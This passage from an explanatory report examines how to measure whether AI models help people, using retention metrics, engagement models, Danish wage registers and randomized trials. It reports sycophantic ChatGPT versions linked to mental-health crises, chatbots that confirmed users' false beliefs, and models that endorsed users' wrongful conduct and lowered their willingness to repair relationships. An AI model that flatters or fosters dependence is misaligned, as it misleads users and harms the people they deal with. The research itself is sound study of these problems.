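The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates, which included this version, had been too sycophantic. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT was the cause. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people were returning every day for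 many hours that spring and summer, and a retention rate counts each of those visits as a success.

### Counting who comes back

A company calculates retention by taking a cohort, meaning everyone who first used the product in the same period, and counting how many use it again later. Here is an invented cohort of 1,000 people who first tried an assistant in the same week.

| Weeks after first use | People active that week | Retention |
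|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 520 | 52% |
| 4 | 400 | 40% |
| 12 | 330 | 33% |

The company always divides by the original 1,000. Someone who skips week 4 but returns in week 12 counts as lost in one row and retained in the next, so the choice of week affects the result.

Retention differs from the number of active users, which companies quote more often. If 3,000 people join a month later and only 900 (30%) are active after four weeks, the company has many more active users than the first cohort gave it, even though each newcomer is less likely to stay. Advertising or a new market can raise the number of daily users without any improvement in the assistant.

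Firms like retention partly because it costs them almost nothing to measure. By the formula that gave 24,400 patients per group for the Nairobi clinics, detecting a rise in retention from 40% to 41% takes about 37,800 users per group. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so the two groups together would have been about 0.015% of them. Retention also records what people do, which avoids the flattering answers that participants sometimes give researchers. And because it is measured later than a click, it can reflect problems that users discover after rating an answer. A user might give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer about visas, then learn at the airport that it was wrong and stop using the assistant.

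### When quitting is informative

The best argument for measuring benefit by retention is that people tend to abandon things that don't help them. They know more about their own lives than any grader does, and switching to a rival is usually easy. If a product keeps its users for a year, that is evidence of benefit that a single rating can't provide.

How well return visits measure benefit depends on whether people notice bad help. Suppose users quit at the first wrong answer they notice. One assistant is wrong 10% of the time and another 20%, and everyone asks ten questions.

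| Share of errors that users notice | Retention with 10% errors | Retention with 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35% | 11% |
| One in ten | 90% | 82% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Retention should therefore be a good guide to the benefit people get from code that either runs or doesn't, but a poor one for advice whose faults stay hidden. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, so they had no reason to stop using it. The same was true of the Claude users who still held false beliefs that Claude had confirmed.

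People also stop using an assistant for good reasons. A man who gets over a breakup stops asking about it, and a family that has sorted out its visas may not need travel advice for another year. An assistant that resolved such problems in one conversation could have lower retention than one that prolonged them.

### More time, less benefit

People can also return out of habit, as with the daily craving for Derek Parfit's drug. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models mathematically how this misleads a company. It starts with a party guest who has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

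Their model treats a person as two decision-makers. One is deliberate and decides whether to visit a platform at all. The other is impulsive and can keep the visit going. The person sees a series of items, such as posts or videos, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item while the deliberate self is still interested.
- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
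- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- p is the chance, after each item, that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, the person gains v − W per item for an average of 1 ÷ (1 − q) items. In the second, she has had enough, but impulse keeps her there for an average of p ÷ (1 − p) further items, and each one costs her W. Adding the phases gives:

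expected benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

expected length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, she stays away. The table works this out for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Moreishness (p) | Lasting interest (q) | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.8 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
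| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

A company that sees visits lengthen from 5 items to 10 can't tell whether the benefit to users has doubled or disappeared. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit, and any further increase in moreishness makes her quit abruptly. The company in their model is trying to make people happy, but it wrongly assumes that they want whatever they consume.

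Some moreishness can be worth having if it comes with better content. Suppose v = 2 + p in the example above. The benefit then rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 when p is 0.55, at 6.2 items per visit. After that, the benefit falls as visits get longer, reaching zero at 14.5 items. The same change in a company's figures can therefore accompany a rise in benefit at first and a fall later.

In the model, return visits are a better measure of benefit than time spent, because the deliberate self decides whether to visit. A user who comes back expects to gain something. But she comes back whether she expects to gain 5 or 0.1. Retention therefore stays high as the benefit shrinks, and collapses only when no benefit is left.

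Even this limited reassurance depends on assumptions that an assistant could break. The user has to estimate correctly what a visit is worth to her, which she can't do if the assistant has misled her. She also has to decide deliberately, but people open apps out of habit. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out how past use of an addictive product changes what a person gets from it later.

Using return visits to measure benefit also assumes that the value of the alternative is fixed. Suppose an evening with friends is worth 1 to someone and an evening with a chatbot is worth 0.9. She tries the chatbot for a few months out of curiosity, her friends stop calling, and the value of an evening without it falls to 0.5. Going back to the chatbot every night is now the right choice, but she is worse off than before she started.

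### OpenAI's stated goals since the update

In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company said it cared more about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. It also began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. But it still treated daily, weekly or monthly return visits as a sign that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to".

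The model supports roughly this distinction. The distinction also suits OpenAI commercially, since the company said in the same statement that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe long term. Nobody outside the company can check how much weight it gives each measure.

Later reports suggest that visits still matter a great deal to OpenAI. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October 2025 that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman asked staff in December to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. OpenAI's undated statement about its growth, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, cites record numbers of daily and weekly users.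 Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that keeping subscribers remained a challenge.

By contrast, the default model that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). This should reduce moreishness, because each such question encourages people to send another message.

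### Longer chats and lonelier people

Kleinberg and colleagues had posts and videos in mind. Experiments are needed to find out whether heavy use of an assistant benefits people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and used well-being scales and similar questionnaires to measure loneliness and time spent with other people.

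Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, with a range from 1 minute to nearly 28. Those who used it for longer were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

Fang and colleagues assigned only a minimum chat time, and participants chose how much longer to chat, so the study doesn't establish that long chats make people lonely. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also want to talk more. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day doesn't remove this problem, because the breakup came later. Loneliness fell very slightly over the month on average, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain the drop.

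The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, so the effect on time is clear. The expressive voice led people to talk for 42% longer than text did. The effects on well-being are harder to interpret.

| | Text | Neutral voice | Expressive voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Loneliness compared with text (scale of 1 to 4) | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
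| Emotional dependence compared with text (scale of 1 to 5) | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |

The last two rows compare people who spent the same amount of time, which undoes part of the benefit of random assignment. Suppose that lonely people talk for 6 minutes by text or 8 by voice, and contented people talk for 4 minutes by text or 6 by voice. Among those who talked for 6 minutes, the text users are lonely and the voice users are contented, so voice would look better for people even if it had no effect on anyone.

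The differences are also tiny, since 0.04 points is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Still, the groups that spent the most time were not clearly worse off. Time spent looks no more reliable as a measure of harm than as a measure of benefit.

### Liking an assistant less and missing it more

*Liking* an activity means enjoying it, and *wanting* it means being drawn to do it again. Retention measures wanting. It would also show whether people enjoyed the product if liking and wanting always moved together. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* found no lasting effect of relationship-seeking AI on emotional health, and also tested whether liking and wanting move together. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Meta's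 Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to befriend the user.

In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people came to find the friendly versions less engaging and the colder ones more so. They never found the friendly versions noticeably more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points). An A/B test that ended after one session would have greatly overstated the lasting appeal of friendliness. OpenAI did not give the length of its own test in either of its accounts.

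Attachment went in the opposite direction. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the friendlier versions. It rose in every group over the month, but faster with the friendlier versions, even as participants felt less understood by the chatbot. The friendlier versions also increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship in future.

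Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Some of them may have been sorry to lose a daily routine rather than the chatbot. Moderately friendly versions scored highest on both liking and wanting, so the two measures didn't differ in every respect. A company comparing versions on the first day would have found that the measures agreed, because they diverged only with repeated use.

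The conversation topic, which the researchers also assigned at random, produced a similar divergence. People who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. Over the same period, the personal group's ratings of its helpfulness fell relative to the politics group's. People naturally rely on a chatbot more for personal problems than for policy debates, but that doesn't explain why the difference grew.

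### Assigned use and chosen use

In that trial, 89% of participants completed the month, but this isn't a retention rate because the researchers had asked them to come every weekday. When researchers assign use, they can measure how regular conversations affect people, including those who would have given up after two days, but they can't tell who would have come back on their own. Records of voluntary use show who came back, but not what would have happened to those people if they hadn't.

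GPT-4o stopped being ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, so anyone still using it after that had chosen to. According to Fortune (2026), 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026. Many protested, partly because they found its replacement cold. They may have been the people whom GPT-4o helped most or the people who depended on it most, and counting their daily visits would not distinguish the two.

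A company could learn more by randomly changing how much people use a product while leaving the final choice to them. OpenAI's break reminders would suit this. Suppose that half of users see them and average 16 minutes a day instead of 20, and their loneliness averages 2.16 instead of 2.20. Then:

effect of one extra minute = difference in loneliness ÷ difference in minutes = 0.04 ÷ 4 = 0.01

This estimate applies to the people whom a reminder persuades to leave, who may not include the most dependent users. It is valid only if the reminder affects loneliness solely by shortening the chat, so a reminder that also suggested calling a friend would make the estimate invalid.

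Taking a product away is a more direct test of whether regular users benefit from it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments that induced people to give up social media. On average, the participants seemed no less happy without it, and some seemed happier, even though they had been choosing to use it. A similar experiment with assistants would need people willing to stop using them, and such people can be hard to recruit. In METR's second trial, many developers refused to give up AI even for half of their tasks.

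## Danish pay records compared with workers' reports of time saved

A company's usage data show what people do in its product, but not whether their lives outside it improve. Employers, tax offices, schools and courts also collect data about people, for reasons unrelated to evaluating AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used such records in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* to study chatbots in the Danish labour market. Users estimated that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working hours, but the records showed no detectable change in their pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

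### From a survey to the wage register

Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, invited 115,000 workers to take a survey in late 2023 and 115,000 in late 2024, using the digital mailbox that every Dane has. The workers were in 11 occupations in which chatbots seemed likely to save time: teaching, journalism, law, accounting, marketing, software development, IT support, customer support, financial advice, human resources and office administration.

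Statistics Denmark had picked these people from its registers, so it could link their answers to a monthly record of the pay, hours and occupation of everyone with a job in Denmark. The record, which the tax authorities compile, goes back to 2008, so the researchers knew what people had earned before ChatGPT existed.

Of the people invited in 2024, 24,796 (about 22%) completed the survey and could be matched to the records. The records show that respondents were about three years older and earned roughly 3% more than other workers in these occupations. As a further check, Statistics Denmark randomly varied the lottery prize offered for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. The largest prize raised the response rate from about 20% to 23%, and people gave similar answers whichever prize they were offered. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the three-quarters of people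 who wouldn't respond even for the largest prize.

### How much time users said they saved

About 60% of respondents had used a chatbot for work. Humlum and Vestergaard asked these users how often they used one and roughly how much time it saved on days they used it, then converted the answers into a share of all working hours.

Suppose a journalist uses a chatbot once a week and says it saves her between 15 minutes and an hour. The researchers count this as 37.5 minutes on one day in five, or 7.5 minutes per eight-hour day, which is 1.6% of her time. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.5%.

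| Occupation | Users who said they saved time | Estimated saving as a share of users' working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing professionals | 90% | 6.1% |
| Software developers | 84% | 5.6% |
| HR professionals | 84% | 3.5% |
| Office clerks | 69% | 2.2% |
| Teachers | 64% | 0.7% |
| All 11 occupations | 76% | 3.0% |

### Comparing changes in pay

In 2024, chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than non-users in the same occupation whose employers didn't. They had already earned about 9% more before ChatGPT came out, so a researcher with only the 2024 records might have attributed the whole gap to chatbots.

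Humlum and Vestergaard avoided this by comparing changes in pay, a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in users' pay − change in non-users' pay

For example, if users' pay rises from 436,000 to 457,800 kroner and non-users' pay rises from 400,000 to 420,000, both groups gain 5% and the estimated effect is zero. The method assumes that the two groups' pay would have grown at the same rate without chatbots. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the growth rates matched beforehand. Users' pay had been growing slightly faster, so the main estimates also subtract the difference in trends.

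These estimates are close to zero for both pay and hours, and their 95% intervals exclude average effects larger than 2% in either direction. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no significant effect on pay in any single occupation, although those estimates are less precise. There was no detectable change in pay even for people who used chatbots every day or who reported saving more than an hour on the days they used them.

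### What a 2% limit leaves possible

If users save 3% of their time and produce 3% more as a result, the effect on their pay depends on how much of the gain they receive:

effect on pay = time saved × share of the gain that reaches the worker

The interval excludes the 3% rise in pay that workers would see if they received the whole gain, but allows the 1.5% rise they would see if they received half. For someone earning 450,000 kroner a year, a 1.5% rise is 6,750 kroner, so the records rule out a large average rise in pay but not a worthwhile one. According to FlowingData (2025), which quotes Ars Technica, the first version of the study excluded effects larger than 1%, so the latest version allows for a larger benefit than early news coverage suggested.

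Subtracting the trend may also hide part of a slow gain. The researchers estimated the trend from the whole period, including the two years after ChatGPT's release, so they would have counted some of a gradual rise in pay as trend. This seems to have happened with their estimates of time worked in the latest occupation. The month-by-month estimates show that by December 2024 users were working about 4% of a full-time job more in that occupation, which suggests that more of them had recently switched. Subtracting the trend gives only 1.3% for 2024. For pay, the month-by-month estimates exclude effects larger than 3%. If the effect is growing slowly, 3% is the safer limit, and it barely excludes even the case in which workers receive the whole gain.

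A much tighter limit would be hard to achieve because people's pay changes for many other reasons. After adjusting for occupation, age, gender and experience, the researchers found that changes in pay still had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. With that much variation, a simple comparison needs about 14,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1% effect.

Pay grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who switched occupation than for other employed Danes. This difference isn't good evidence that chatbots raised pay, because most of the comparison group stayed in the same occupation, and people often switch to earn more. Comparing these users with non-users who also switched would be fairer. Even then, some people may have started using a chatbot because they were new to the job.

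### Where the saved time might have gone

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the reported savings are wrong. The developers in METR's study misjudged their savings, and Danish workers had no better way of knowing how long a job would have taken without a chatbot. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that inflated reports fully explain the gap, partly because 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. But people can report their earnings correctly and still misjudge how much time they saved.

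Alternatively, workers may really have saved time and used it to rest or to do better work. If a salaried clerk starts leaving at four but her employer still reports a full day, the register shows no change. The study reports that 85% of users who saved time spent it on other tasks, 7% on breaks and 6% on leisure, but the questionnaire only asked what they would *expect* to do if a chatbot saved them time. Some may also have been reluctant to admit in an official survey that they would take longer breaks. Chatbots may have brought real benefits that no register records, since about half of users said that chatbots had improved the quality of their work and a fifth said that they enjoyed their jobs more.

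Chatbots also create work. Some teachers said they now had to look for homework written by AI, and a tenth of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of chatbots. A teacher who saves 20 minutes on lesson plans but spends 20 minutes checking essays for AI writing may report the saving accurately and still save no time overall.

The gains may instead have gone to employers, who could get more work for the same wages. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't test this because their data on company finances ended in 2022. Patria.cz's *Víkendář* summarises a survey of about 5,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 89% said that AI hadn't affected their productivity over the past three years, and the average estimated gain was 0.29%. An average this small could still be consistent with the Danish workers' reports. The 11 Danish occupations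 account for about a fifth of all hours worked, so if 60% of people in them saved 3% of their time and nobody else saved any, the average across the economy would be 0.36%. But managers are guessing too, so their estimates can't confirm those of the workers.

Finally, the gains may not have reached pay yet. Most of these workers negotiate with their employers only once a year, and companies were still training staff and working out how to use the tools. However, people who had adopted ChatGPT by late 2023 showed no gain in pay by the end of 2024, which is some evidence against a short delay.

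The table shows what each explanation predicts, other things being equal.

| Explanation | Speed on timed tasks | Hours actually worked | Output per paid hour | Pay in later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports are wrong | No faster | Same | Same | Same |
| Workers take the time as leisure | Faster | Fewer | Same | Same |
| Workers do better work | Faster | Same | Higher if output includes quality | May rise |
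| Employers keep the gain | Faster | Same | Higher | Same |
| Pay is slow to respond | Faster | Same | Higher | Rises |

The Danish pay records cover only the last column, for just two years. Researchers could separate the explanations by randomly assigning teams to get a chatbot, timing a sample of their tasks, asking workers to keep diaries of when they actually stop work, and linking the timings and diaries to company accounts and payroll for several years. The last two explanations differ only in later pay, so researchers can't separate them until those pay records are available.

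### A later study finds fewer new hires

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), which Denmark's central bank published that September, did find a change in the registers, but in employment. The researchers used an official survey to identify companies that first reported using AI in 2023. They estimated the path each company's employment had followed in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far it departed from that path.

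Employment at companies that adopted AI fell 6% below its earlier path after two years and 11% below it by late 2025, compared with similar companies that reported no use of AI. The whole gap came from companies with fewer than 100 full-time workers, where employment fell about 15% below. For example, if such a company had 50 employees at the end of 2022 and was adding two a year, it would have been on course for 56 by the end of 2025, and a 15% gap would leave it with about 48. Adopters shrank mostly by hiring less rather than by dismissing people. Employment fell about 25% below the earlier path in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% below it in others, while wages were unaffected.

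Humlum and Vestergaard, by contrast, found that workplaces that encouraged chatbots hadn't changed their employment by more than 2%. The two results may be compatible. Their data end in 2024, before much of the gap had opened. About nine in ten of the workers they sampled were in the public sector or in private firms with at least 25 employees, so small companies have little effect on the result. The studies also define adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard used workers' reports of whether their employer encouraged AI, while the other study used companies' reports of whether they used it.

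Slower hiring at small companies would be consistent with employers keeping the gains by doing the same work with fewer new people. But about half of the companies using AI said that it hadn't yet been profitable, and Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the fall in hiring. A company might buy AI tools and stop hiring because it expects a poor year.

Denmark's central bank found no clear effect of AI adoption on total employment. Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, said this suggested that people who might have joined the companies that adopted AI had found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).

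Unlike studies that find no effect on earnings, *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) reports that earnings rose after ChatGPT's release in occupations highly exposed to language models. The study compared whole occupations, so its estimate covers people who never used a chatbot and includes the effects of anything else that changed earnings in those occupations at the time. Even if the estimate is right for the occupations, it doesn't show that chatbot users gained more than their colleagues.

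### A business adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

The Danish researchers couldn't control who used a chatbot. By contrast, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs to get an AI business adviser that ran on GPT-4, and followed them for five months.

The published article, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no significant average effect on revenue and profit. However, owners whose businesses had been doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. If half the owners were in each group, the average effect would be a gain of 2.5%, probably too small for a trial of this size to detect. Even if small businesses' revenue varied no more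 than Danish salaries, the interval around the average would extend more than 4 percentage points either way.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference seems to come from which suggestions they followed. Experts grading the advice might therefore have given both groups' advice the same score.

The revenue and profit figures appear to come from the owners rather than from tax or bank records, since the study's appendix covers measurement under "Survey Questions and Measurement". Random assignment makes the comparison fair but doesn't stop an adviser from changing how people report. Suppose an owner takes in 10,000 shillings a week and remembers spending 6,000, so she reports a profit of 4,000. The adviser suggests that she write down her costs, and she finds that they are really 7,000. Her reported profit falls by a quarter although her business hasn't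 changed. Bank or mobile-payment records would help detect this but would miss cash sales.

The Kenyan trial has a fair comparison but probably relies on owners' own reports. The Danish study uses independent pay records, but its conclusions depend on the assumption that users and non-users would otherwise have fared similarly. Researchers could avoid both problems by randomly offering people an assistant and then measuring the results in official records.

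### Records as a yardstick

Once researchers have permission and a way to link the data, following another thousand people costs very little, because nobody has to telephone them or persuade them to fill in another form. People who change employers also stay in the data. Flattery from a chatbot can't change how much a worker's employer pays her.

The most obvious drawback of pay records is that pay responds slowly to AI, even though the register is up to date within months. ynet's *מפטרת בלי בעיה* reports that Krogstrup doesn't expect AI to have a material effect on Denmark's overall figures until at least the end of 2028. Both versions of an assistant may have been retired by then, so a developer choosing between them can't wait that long.

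Records can also be too coarse. Monthly wage payments revealed a gap, but when Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis with annual balance sheets from the same companies, the interval ran from about −8% to +5%. Researchers who had only the annual accounts could easily have concluded that there was no gap.

Few countries make it as easy as Denmark does to link survey answers to pay records, and even there data-protection law applies. The survey's invitation letter promised that researchers would use the answers only for statistical and scientific purposes, and would delete or archive them once they no longer needed them for the study. The linked data's only information about chatbot use is what people reported. Adding their conversations would show what the assistant advised, but would require people to disclose far more about themselves.

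The main limit of administrative records is that an office records only what it needs for its own work. If a housing charity offered tenants an assistant to help them fight eviction, court records would show which tenants lost their homes, but not which of them agreed to leave early because the assistant frightened them. Likewise, a school's records of who passed mathematics would not show which pupils came to hate it.

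### When AI fills in the records

Records are a useful check because the assistant had no part in making them. This becomes less true as offices use AI to write records, as with the clinical notes in Nairobi. Wage records are fairly safe from this problem because each entry corresponds to money that somebody received. Descriptions and categories can more easily change when the facts they record have not.

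Denmark's occupation codes show how a change in record-keeping could mislead researchers. The survey and the register agreed on people's occupations in 87% of cases. Humlum and Vestergaard think the register is often wrong when the two disagree, because companies generally don't update the code when an existing employee changes role. If some companies let AI fill in their monthly returns and it updated every code, the register would show many people changing occupation when nobody had changed roles at that time. If these companies also encouraged chatbots, a researcher would wrongly find that encouraging chatbots helps people change occupation. This probably didn't affect the Danish results, since users were no more likely to have switched at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't, but a study covering 2026 would have to check for it.

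Researchers can reduce the risk by preferring entries that record an event, such as a payment or an eviction, over entries that someone wrote. They can also ask offices to log which entries AI drafted and to have staff complete a random sample without it. If AI-drafted and unaided entries differ for similar cases, researchers can estimate how much of an apparent benefit comes from how the entries were written. Offices would have to start while they still have staff who are used to writing records unaided.

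## Flattering advice and the people it is about

A third-party effect is a gain or loss to someone other than the user. Pay records cover the worker who used a chatbot but leave out the colleague who corrected its output and the applicant who lost a job to that worker. Personal advice often has third-party effects because it is often about someone else. If a man asks whether he was right to shout at his sister, for example, the answer affects her too.

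In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots answer questions about conflicts with other people and how the answers affect the people who ask. People preferred a chatbot that took their side, but they were less willing to make up with the other person after getting its answers than after getting answers from a chatbot that criticised them.

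### How often chatbots take the user's side

The researchers gave 11 language models 11,587 questions and statements about things people had done or were thinking of doing. They then calculated how often each model explicitly approved:

endorsement rate = approving answers ÷ (approving answers + disapproving answers)

| What the models responded to | Number | People's endorsement rate | Models' average rate |
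|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | – | 47% |

According to the paper's summary, models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, since a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The average gap in the first two rows is roughly that size.

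The Reddit figure is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same study, the models had to choose between two verdicts on each post, so a model choosing at random would have sided with the poster about half the time. To show a bias towards the user, researchers would also need to test posts where Reddit sided with the poster, and check whether the models wrongly blamed those posters as often as they wrongly sided with the others.

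The ordinary requests are better evidence because people answered them too, and approved far less often than the models did. But the approval rate excludes answers that were neutral or only implied approval, which left 885 of a typical model's 3,027 answers. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the excluded answers in other ways. They tested the models between March and August 2025, so current assistants may behave differently.

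### Three experiments on quarrels

In two experiments, 1,605 Americans imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about disputes with relatives, housemates or others. Each post's author was in the wrong according to Reddit users but not according to GPT-4o. Participants read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it.

In the third experiment, 800 people each talked with GPT-4o for eight turns about a real quarrel from their past. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

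Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right. They also rated whether they should apologise, try to make things better and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these three ratings into a score for willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows how the flattering reply changed the average answers compared with the critical one. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

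| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, named source varied (801 people) | Real quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
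| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. The published intervals imply that in the real quarrels, flattery raised rated quality by about 0.33 standard deviations and lowered willingness to repair by about 0.26. If willingness to repair is a good outcome, flattery's effects on rated quality and on outcome differ by nearly 0.6 standard deviations.

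Making the reply warm or machine-like, or telling people that a person had written it, didn't detectably change its effect on their judgment of the quarrel. They rated the same words 0.64 points higher for quality when told that a person had written them, so people can trust an adviser less without being less influenced by it. Participants also often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair".

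The experiments don't show which kind of reply changed people's minds, because every reply was either flattering or critical. The critical chatbot may have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, and they explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. They could have asked another group to write about their quarrel without getting a reply.

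Less willingness to apologise is also not always a loss. A woman whose housemate bullies her may be better off if a chatbot talks her out of apologising. In the imagined quarrels, Reddit users had read the story and blamed its author. For the real ones, however, the researchers asked for ambiguous situations and heard only the participant's account. Hearing from the other person would help them judge whether the participant was in the wrong.

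### Asking the other person

The study took no measurements from the other party. It came closest by asking people to write a letter to the other person in their imagined quarrel. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Writing a letter is closer to behaviour than giving a rating is, but nobody received the letters. The Claude users who regretted messages that Claude had drafted for them also described only their own side.

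An easy next step would be to show the letters to strangers, without saying which chatbot the writer had used, and ask how they would feel if they received one. Strangers can judge whether an apology sounds sincere, but they don't know what it would mean to this particular sister.

To measure how flattering advice affects the person it is about, researchers would have to recruit pairs of people, such as couples, siblings or housemates, who both agree in advance. One person in each pair would use a randomly chosen version of the assistant whenever the two quarrelled. A few weeks later, the researchers would ask each person separately whether they had talked, whether anyone had apologised and how close they felt. The assistant would find it hard to influence the other person's answers directly, because that person never talks to it.

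Such a study would need many more people than the roughly 400 per group that Cheng and colleagues had. If the flattering version worsened the other person's view of the relationship by 0.1 standard deviations, well under half its effect on users' intentions, researchers would need about 1,570 pairs per group to detect it. Pairs who agree to take part are probably on better terms than most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel, and the study's questions could restart an argument. The researchers would also have to keep each person from learning what the other said.

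### A hundred applicants for ten jobs

The loss to other people is easier to count when they are competing for something. Suppose 100 equally good applicants compete for 10 jobs, so each has a 10% chance. Then 50 of them use AI to write their applications, and their chance rises to 14%. Employers still have only 10 jobs, so the chance for the other 50 falls to 6%.

| | Nobody uses AI | Half use AI | Everyone uses AI |
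|---|---|---|---|
| Chance for a user | – | 14% | 10% |
| Chance for a non-user | 10% | 6% | – |
| People hired | 10 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |

Comparing users with non-users gives a benefit of 14 − 6 = 8 percentage points. Half of that difference comes from users' gains and half from non-users' losses, and the total number of hires stays the same. A researcher who assumed that everybody could gain 8 points would predict 18 hires for 10 jobs.

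Even a large randomized trial would produce the same misleading 8 points. The two groups compete for the same jobs, so the control group doesn't show what would have happened without AI. Statisticians call this interference, which means that one participant's outcome depends on what other participants receive.

The definition of benefit as Y(1) − Y(0) assumes that there is no interference. To allow for it, write Y(1, s) for a person's average outcome with the help when a share s of everyone has it, and Y(0, s) for the outcome without it:

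what an ordinary trial estimates = Y(1, 50%) − Y(0, 50%) = 14 − 6 = 8

effect of giving AI to everyone = Y(1, 100%) − Y(0, 0%) = 10 − 10 = 0

### CVs and cover letters

In June and July 2021, a large online job market randomly gave half of its 480,948 new jobseekers a tool that corrected their writing as they filled in their profile, which serves as their CV. van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, analysed the 194,700 who finished a profile and won the platform's approval. Of those with the tool, 3.34% found work within a month, compared with 3.09% of those without it. This is a relative increase of 8% (confidence interval 3% to 13%), or about 240 extra people hired.

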